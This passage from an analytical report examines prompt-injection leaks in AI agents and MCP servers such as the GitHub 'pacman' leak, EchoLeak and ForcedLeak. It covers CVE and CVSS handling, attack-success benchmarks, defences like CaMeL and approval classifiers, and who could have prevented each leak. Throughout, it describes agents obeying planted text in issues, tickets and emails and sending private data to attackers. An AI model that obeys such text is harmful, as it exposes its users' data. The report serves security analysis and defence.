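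Microsoft's records, and Amazon's for Kiro Web, show that a vendor can issue a CVE even when customers have nothing to install.

The explanation also fails for GitHub and Supabase. In 2025 developers could run both companies' MCP servers themselves, so they had software to update when the companies added protections.

### No defect in any one product

GitHub and Supabase can more plausibly say that their software had no defect. The CVE definition requires a weakness in a product, and a leak that needs a server, a client and a model may not come from a weakness in any one of them. The CVE records of two Atlassian servers support this explanation. The community-made mcp-atlassian has received CVEs for ordinary coding flaws, while Atlassian's official server has none for Cato's attack, in which the server worked as designed. An agent could obey a hostile ticket through either server, but the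 CVEs are for coding flaws, which an engineer can find and repair.

Other records show that a CNA can find a defect in an agent's design. VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVEs for other people's software, published CVE-2026-114107 for Vibe-Trading, an open-source agent. An attacker could plant instructions in a web page that made the agent run commands on the user's computer. VulnCheck attributed this flaw, and one in another agent, LangAlpha, partly to the lack of any approval step. Capsule similarly complained that Agentforce let agents send email unsupervised by default, though sending email is less dangerous than running commands.

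The closest parallel to the pacman leak is Context7, an MCP server that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes the Context7 flaw as CVE-2026-75130, credited to a researcher at Noma Security. An attacker could put hostile text in a feature called Custom AI Instructions, and the server delivered it to other companies' agents, which could then send the attacker a developer's credentials and delete files. As with GitHub, one company's server supplied the text and another's agent followed it. But Context7 is easier to fault because it delivered the text through a feature meant for instructions, while GitHub's server only returned what a stranger had written.

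When a flaw spreads from one product to others that use it, the CVE rules base the number of CVEs on whether the shared function can be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE. If not, a single CVE covers them all. Someone who thinks no agent can safely combine private data with strangers' text would therefore want a single CVE for all leaks of this kind, from which customers would learn almost nothing. Someone who thinks narrow permissions and approval steps are good enough would want a separate CVE for each product that lacks them.

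ForcedLeak and RovoBlast more likely lack CVEs because Salesforce's Agentforce and Atlassian's Rovo are hosted than because there was no defect. ForcedLeak's expired domain and RovoBlast's link were both defects by any ordinary standard.

### Vendor reluctance

Hosting and the lack of a clear defect explain most of the missing CVEs, but not the one for Anthropic's code-review tool. Anthropic had rated the tool's flaw critical, and some projects were still running old versions. The rules recommend a CVE when a vulnerability could cause significant harm or when other people need to act, and both conditions applied. Anthropic said it had not built the tool to withstand prompt injection. Users should be warned about that limitation, but they still need a record of the flaw.

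Companies' reluctance to issue CVEs is hard to prove because they rarely explain why they did not issue one, but the ten most recent records in CIRCL's list are suggestive. Outside CNAs assigned six of them, mostly for small open-source projects. Vendors assigned the other four for their own products, but two of those are the apparent typing errors, and the other two are Amazon's. An outsider can publish a record about a small project that isn't a CNA more easily than about Salesforce or GitHub, because the small project has no right of first refusal.

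GitHub itself assigned one of the six, CVE-2026-102344, to an editor called Lavish. The editor's local server did not check who was making a request, so a website could use it to read a user's files and send text to the user's AI agent. The missing check is a conventional flaw, so the CVE is consistent with how GitHub judges its own MCP server.

Finders share some of the responsibility. They could have asked a Root to intervene after publishing, and Noma had at least one route to a record, since its researcher has a CVE for Context7. But an appeal takes time, and a memorable name and a news story bring a finder attention with or without a CVE. Workload may also matter, since participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described a sharp rise in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms produced with AI. That is a weak excuse for a company that has already confirmed and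 fixed a flaw, because a CVE record can be a few sentences long.

### One letter in the severity score

When a leak does get a CVE, the argument about the user's role comes up again in its CVSS scoring. CVSS 3.1 bases its score on eight entries, each with a short code. If an outsider's text makes an agent reveal private data, a scorer could plausibly enter that the attacker works over a network (AV:N), that the attack is not complex (AC:L), and that the attacker needs no account (PR:N). UI:N means that no user has to take part. The damage stays within one system's authority (S:U) and is a serious loss of confidentiality (C:H), with nothing altered (I:N) or shut down (A:N).

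The formula turns each entry into a number, adds a part for impact to a part for ease of exploitation, and rounds up to one decimal place:

- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Exploitability with no user interaction: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Score: 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

If the scorer changes only UI:N to UI:R, meaning the attack needs a user to act, the last factor in the exploitability line falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability becomes 2.84, the total becomes 6.43, and the score is 6.5. The rating drops from high to medium, because high begins at 7.0.

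Either UI:R or UI:N is defensible for the pacman leak. The owner had to ask Claude to look at the issues, which supports UI:R, but never opened the attacker's issue or clicked anything in it, which supports UI:N. The scores for SearchLeak in different databases also differ between UI:R and UI:N.

Amazon has scored two similar flaws differently on whether an attack requires user interaction. Both were in Strands Agents Tools, a package for building agents, and both let a crafted prompt defeat a safeguard. In CVE-2026-115415, the prompt turned off the masking of secret keys. Amazon scored this flaw 6.5, with exactly the UI:R (user interaction required) description above. In CVE-2026-78379, the prompt bypassed a step that asked a human for consent before running code, and Amazon scored it as requiring no user interaction. There may be a technical reason for the difference, but neither record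 includes one.

The newer CVSS 4.0 classes user interaction as passive if the user is doing something ordinary and active if the user deliberately engages with what the attacker prepared. VulnCheck chose passive for both Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, whose users only had to let the agent read a page. Passive also fits the pacman owner better. GitHub's stated reason for excluding such reports, however, describes active interaction.

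A CVSS score drops by about one point when an attack needs the user to take part. Under GitHub's bounty rules, and in Atlassian's remarks about untrusted content, the user's role can be grounds for saying there is no vulnerability at all. CVSS can't be used to resolve that disagreement, because people apply it only after somebody has decided that a vulnerability exists. But its scoring of attacks that need a user's help does show that this need isn't enough by itself to disqualify a flaw.

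### What a CVE would add

The lack of a CVE hurts customers most when they run the affected software themselves, because scanners won't flag an old copy of a product such as Anthropic's review tool. Many organizations also set patch deadlines by CVE and severity. US federal agencies, for instance, must meet the deadlines that the cybersecurity agency CISA sets in its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, which identifies each flaw by its CVE. *No CVE, No Problem*, from the vulnerability management vendor Zafran, argues that the lack of these identifiers delays repair after a flaw is discovered.

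For a hosted service, a CVE is useful mainly for investigating past exposure. A company that used Agentforce before Salesforce fixed SalesBleed might want to search its logs for strange web addresses, and it could use a dated record to work out which weeks to check. Public records would also let customers compare vendors, though the comparison would be unfair at present, since Microsoft has more CVEs than Salesforce partly because it discloses more. A vendor that worries about looking worse has a reason to publish less, unless its competitors publish too.

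Critics worry about issuing CVEs for a behavior that no patch removes. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that susceptibility to hostile input is a property of language models in general. A CVE for one model would only repeat that fact, and its users could take no action in response. If a scanner raised the same permanent alert for every agent, security teams would soon learn to ignore it.

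This is a strong argument against a CVE for Claude or GPT, but a weak one against CVEs for the products in these cases. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that runs a malicious query as designed, and places the fault in the application that passed the query along. By that reasoning, flaws in Agentforce and Rovo can qualify for CVEs. A CVE Program working group reached a similar view in a draft guide to AI vulnerabilities, which covers prompt injection. The group told the CVE Board in October 2025 that most problems arise in applications, not in models.

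Records could also be more informative than Microsoft's have been. A CVE Program pilot project recommends stating the configurations and conditions an attack depends on. A record for the pacman leak could list two conditions, a token covering both public and private repositories and an agent that acts without approval. An owner could change either one, even though no patch would make the agent immune to a stranger's instructions.

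### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" fits an agent's tendency to obey planted text fairly well. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A researcher's demonstration on test accounts doesn't trigger this duty. The law covers software that customers install, such as Cursor, and any remote service from the manufacturer that the software needs to work. It generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website, so whether it applies to Agentforce or Rovo may depend on whether the service supports an installed product, such as a phone app. The warnings go to the authorities,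 not the public, so they don't replace a CVE.

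## Model, client, integration or user: who could have prevented the leak

Most of these leaks depended on the model, the client, the integration and the user together, and changing any one of them could have prevented the leak. These changes differ greatly in how reliably they work and what trade-offs they involve.

### The model obeyed a stranger

If Claude had ignored the text planted in the pacman issue, the leak would not have happened, regardless of the rest of the setup. A model that resists planted text protects its users in every client and with every integration, without any configuration. Models differ widely in how well they resist it, so model makers can clearly influence this.

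In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan measured the differences between models in a public competition, with help from government institutes and several AI companies. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

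These rates overstate how often a stranger filing a single ticket would succeed, because the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they needed. But an attacker who keeps trying can succeed more often. Contestants eventually beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

Newer models have done better in some tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using client versions from July (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). With no safeguards in the client, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without safeguards and 5.8% with Codex's automatic reviewer. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions.

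A true attack success rate of about 0.4% could plausibly have produced no successes in the 720 attempts, even if all of them had been independent. Ten runs of the same attack are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The attacks were also tuned against an older Claude model, and nobody adapted them to the models in the test.

Another benchmark reversed the ranking. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) recorded no successful attacks against GPT-5.5 in 949 tries, but a 1.5% success rate against Fable 5. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the attacks in their benchmark. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) show that testing with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. A filter called PIGuard blocked every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% got through when an automated attacker could reword its text after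 learning which attempts had worked.

Customers therefore can't rely on a single injection rate for a model. Gray Swan keeps repeating its competition, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It now also runs a bounty for attacks on agents in production software, which is more relevant to customers because the client may block an action the model attempts.

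### Why 99% is not enough

Model makers' best reply is that nobody knows how to reduce the attack success rate to zero, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that nobody may ever manage it. Training a model to resist planted text lowers the rate, but an attacker can always try another wording.

Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Over 200 attempts, the chance that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To bring that down to 1%, the model would have to resist about 99.995% of attempts, or all but one in 20,000.

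Real attempts are not independent, because text that has failed once will often fail again, which helps the defender. In Gray Swan's competition, however, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, as they would at a constant success rate. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An attacker can rent the same model, test attacks in private, and then file a single ticket containing one that worked.

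David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who practices on the real help desk leaves a record of repeated failed attempts. More broadly, David C advises designing the system as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and limiting those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not suit a language model.

Model makers can be expected to make these leaks rarer, and a company whose model fails 8% of the time bears more responsibility than one whose model fails 0.1% of the time. But a vendor that leaves the whole problem to model makers is relying on a guarantee they can't give.

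### The client mixes the text and runs the tools

The client is the only software that handles the user's request, the stranger's text and every tool call, including calls to other companies' servers. It also combines all that text in one conversation, and the client's maker could separate it again.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does this with two models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues. A "privileged" model reads only this request and writes a short program that fetches the applicants' records, has them summarized, and sends the result to Julie. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary. If a record contains an instruction to email everything to an outside address, it may spoil the summary, but it can't add an email step because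 the program has already been written.

Planted text could still do harm, for instance by changing an address that the program reads from a file. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that data against a policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid emailing private records to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with eliminating nearly all attacks in a standard benchmark at comparable task performance. Later tests found a much higher price:

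- Peters-Gill and colleagues used several cooperating agents and no data policies. Successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial tasks, agents completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and 13.4 points fewer with the two strongest models.
- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The system that the paper proposes completed 59.
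- In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 task runs with its policy checks on.

The last two papers promote rival designs, so their authors had some reason to emphasize CaMeL's drawbacks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues were extending CaMeL, and they also found a substantial loss. They trace most of it to the fixed program. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it encounters unexpected information, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that the privileged model included in the program.

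When one CaMeL agent pasted outside text into its request to another, the second agent treated the text as its user's instruction and leaked the data. Keeping outside text in a separate channel between the agents stopped every attack in the tests.

Client makers can fairly answer that many people use agents for work they can't specify beforehand. Nobody can write the program for "Fix whatever customers reported this morning" until they have read the reports. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often on requests like this, which let the content determine what the agent does. Strict separation therefore limits agents most on the requests where attacks are most likely to succeed.

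According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, since someone has to configure each new capability. Auto mode's classifier takes less upkeep. It now checks whether a pull request or code upload is going to a public repository, because an action that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. The classifier can still miss a leak. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, it missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it.

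### The integration knows whose data it is

An integration's vendor knows things that a client can't reliably infer from the text. GitHub knows whether a repository is private and whether an issue's author can change the code. Atlassian can tell which tickets came from outside. The vendor can use this knowledge to set ordinary access rules, which don't depend on the model's judgment and protect users of every client. It also chooses the default settings, which many users never change.

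A server can check one route for leaks by default and still leave the final decision to the user. GitHub added scanning for passwords and keys in 2025, and users can normally override a block.

Vendors' strongest reply is that they see only part of what the agent does. In the attack on Cursor through Jira, the stolen login token was in the developer's code, not in Jira, so tighter limits on access to Jira's data would not have protected it. Because vendors can't see the conversation, restrictions strict enough to work also get in the way of legitimate users. When somebody proposed that GitHub's server hide text written by people without push access, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called the idea "interesting but crude", since it would filter out many useful contributions. GitHub later adopted it as lockdown mode.

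This reply is much weaker for Rovo, Agentforce and Copilot, because Atlassian, Salesforce and Microsoft run the client as well.

### Users choose the access and click "approve"

flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, a blog post about the GitHub leak, makes the harshest case against the user. The owner gave an agent access to every repository, then turned off the approval prompts or clicked through them. GitHub had offered tokens limited to chosen repositories for years. On this view Invariant Labs had found a bad configuration, and called it a critical vulnerability while selling a product to fix it.

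Users can limit tools as well as data. Since December 2025, an owner has been able to give the agent only selected GitHub tools, such as the two for reading files and pull requests. An agent with only those tools can't post anything to GitHub. GitHub promoted the feature mainly as a way to save space in the model's input, so an owner could easily miss its value for security. For Rovo, Varonis recommends that companies disconnect services they don't use and block access to legal, HR and finance data.

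However, the argument for blaming the user combines two decisions that people make very differently. Users grant access once, with time to think about it, but they approve tool calls dozens or hundreds of times a day in the middle of other work, and the evidence suggests they do it badly.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how often users miss dangerous ones. To measure this, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked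 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published this study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers may have been careless because the projects weren't theirs. The study also covered dangerous commands in general, not only leaks. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that auto mode let through the other 11%.

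The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently can use judgment when the client asks them rarely and about something they can understand. Approval might work well if clients saved it for moments such as when private data is about to be sent out, but client makers decide when to ask.

Supabase told customers to keep approving each call manually, but in the same passage warned them to "beware of user fatigue, it will happen". That fatigue weakens the position of vendors that rely on approval. Users remain responsible for the access they knowingly grant, but it is much less reasonable to blame them for missing one bad call among a hundred.

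### Who could have stopped the pacman leak?

The surest way to prevent the leak was for the owner to give the agent a token limited to the pacman repository. Creating one takes a few minutes, and the owner would have lost nothing because the request concerned only that repository. Owners who work on both public and private code could use a separate token for each, but this helps only if the agent never has both tokens in the same conversation.

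Anthropic made both the model and the client. As the model's maker, it could have made Claude less likely to follow the instructions in the issue, but it couldn't have ruled that out. Claude 4 Opus was among the best-trained models of its time, and Invariant Labs found that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack too.

As the client's maker, Anthropic had a better option, which was to make an exception to "Always Allow" and ask again whenever an agent that had read a private repository was about to post in a public one. The owner would have seen a single question about a pull request that contained their salary. People who combine public and private work would have had a few more permission prompts to answer. CaMeL would also have stopped the leak, because a program for looking at open issues does not need to read other repositories or open a pull request. But CaMeL would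 have made Claude Desktop worse at many other tasks.

GitHub could have made Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session a default that owners could lift, which would have protected users of any client. It could also have labeled each result as public or private to help clients, which would barely have inconvenienced its users.

flyingpenguin is right that the owner could have prevented the leak, and right that GitHub's code had no flaw. It doesn't follow that the owner should have been the only safeguard. A narrow token protects only the owners who think of it, whereas an exception to "Always Allow" would have protected every user of Claude Desktop at little cost. Of all the parties, Anthropic was in the best position to prevent the leak, as the maker of the client more than as the maker of the model.

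### The cases compared

In the table below, a dash means that no bounty or CVE is known. The last column does not list companies in their role as model makers, because better training could have made most of these leaks rarer but could not have ruled any of them out.

| Leak | Finder's claim | Vendor's ruling | What changed | Bounty | CVE | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
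| GitHub MCP server (pacman) | Critical, but no flaw in the server's code | None known | Secret scanning, hidden-text filter, optional lockdown mode | – | – | Client, user or GitHub |
| GitLost | Public issue exposes private repositories | None known | Documentation | – | – | GitHub or customer |
| CamoLeak | Images carry out private code | Accepted | Copilot Chat stopped showing images | – | – | GitHub |
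| Supabase MCP server | Ticket exposes the whole database | Not specific to MCP | Warnings around results, new advice | – | – | Supabase, client or user |
| Atlassian MCP server | A risky pattern, not one vendor's flaw | None known | Nothing known | – | – | Client, user or Atlassian |
| RovoBlast | Link runs an attacker's prompt | Accepted, P2 | Links no longer run prompts | $6,000 | – | Atlassian |
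| Rovo, uploaded file | Data leaves with web search off | None known | No confirmed fix | – | – | Atlassian |
| ForcedLeak | Lead form exposes customer records | Accepted | Domain recovered, Trusted URLs enforced | – | – | Salesforce |
| PipeLeak | Insecure default | "Configuration-specific" | Approval for email by default | – | – | Salesforce or customer |
| SalesBleed | Trusted URLs bypass, unapproved Slack posts | No public ruling | URL check fixed, Slack approval added | – | – | Salesforce |
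| EchoLeak | Unopened email exposes private data | Accepted | Fixed on Microsoft's servers | – | CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft |
| Copilot Studio, email agent | One email extracts customer records | Accepted, critical | Apparently a classifier | $8,000 | – | Microsoft or customer |
| ShareLeak | Form text takes over an agent | Accepted | Patched | – | CVE-2026-21520 | Microsoft or customer |
| SearchLeak | Link runs an attacker's prompt | Accepted, critical | Fixed on Microsoft's servers | – | CVE-2026-42824 | Microsoft |
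| CoSnitch | One click exposes connected services | Accepted | Fixed on Microsoft's servers | – | CVE-2026-24301 | Microsoft |
| ReLeak | Unread email, three ways out | Accepted | Three routes closed | – | Three CVEs | Microsoft |
| Cursor and Jira | Ticket exposes a developer's secrets | "A known issue" | Advice only | – | – | Cursor or user |
| Claude's sandbox | Data goes to an attacker's account | Out of scope, then in scope | Route still open in Cowork in January 2026 | – | – | Anthropic |
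| Claude's web page tool | Links reveal personal details | Already known | Tool stopped following links in fetched pages | – | – | Anthropic |
| Comment and Control | Coding agents reveal access keys | All three vendors confirmed it | One command blocked, prompt and documentation changed | $100, $1,337 and $500 | – | Agents' makers or project maintainers |

### When do vendors accept a report?

One hypothesis is that a vendor accepts a report as a bug when it controls the client and can close a specific way for data to get out. CamoLeak, ForcedLeak, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak fit this hypothesis, and RovoBlast does too if closing a way in also counts. Cursor's reply also fits, because although Cursor controls its client, its agent can send data out in many ways.

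The hypothesis also predicts that vendors supplying only the server will reject reports. None of the three vendors that did so accepted one, but this is weak evidence because none is known to have formally ruled on a report. GitHub's later bounty rule for its MCP server supports the prediction better than any of these cases.

Several cases don't fit:

- **Copilot Studio.** Microsoft accepted Zenity's email attack and ShareLeak, although in both the data left through an email action that the customer had chosen to allow. Salesforce at first ruled the other way on PipeLeak, which is so similar that OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) treats it and ShareLeak together. The different rulings probably reflect company policy, since Microsoft grades a flaw by what the attacker obtains.
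- **The uploaded file in Rovo.** Atlassian controlled the client and could have removed the tool that opened web addresses, but it has no known ruling. It may simply have been slow.
- **GitLost.** GitHub supplied the agent's whole environment, and the data left in a public comment. This is a misfit only if GitHub could have closed that exit, and many teams want their agents to answer issues in public.
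- **Comment and Control.** Three companies paid for the report without reliably closing the route. GitHub paid while denying that the problem was a new vulnerability, so a bounty isn't always an acceptance.
- **The fault in lockdown mode.** GitHub issued a CVE for its MCP server even though other companies make many of the clients that use it.

A better predictor of the vendor's response is whether the finder can show that a particular control in the vendor's product failed. This fits lockdown mode, Trusted URLs and the sandbox in ReLeak, and it explains why GitHub reopened its Comment and Control report. Controlling the client still matters, because a company that runs the client has more controls that can fail. But this predictor doesn't explain Microsoft's rulings on Copilot Studio, or Atlassian's silence about a web search setting that didn't keep data inside.

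Both versions are also easier to apply in hindsight. Email looked like a normal part of a sales agent's job until Salesforce required approval for it, which made it look like a way for data to leak that Salesforce could have blocked all along.
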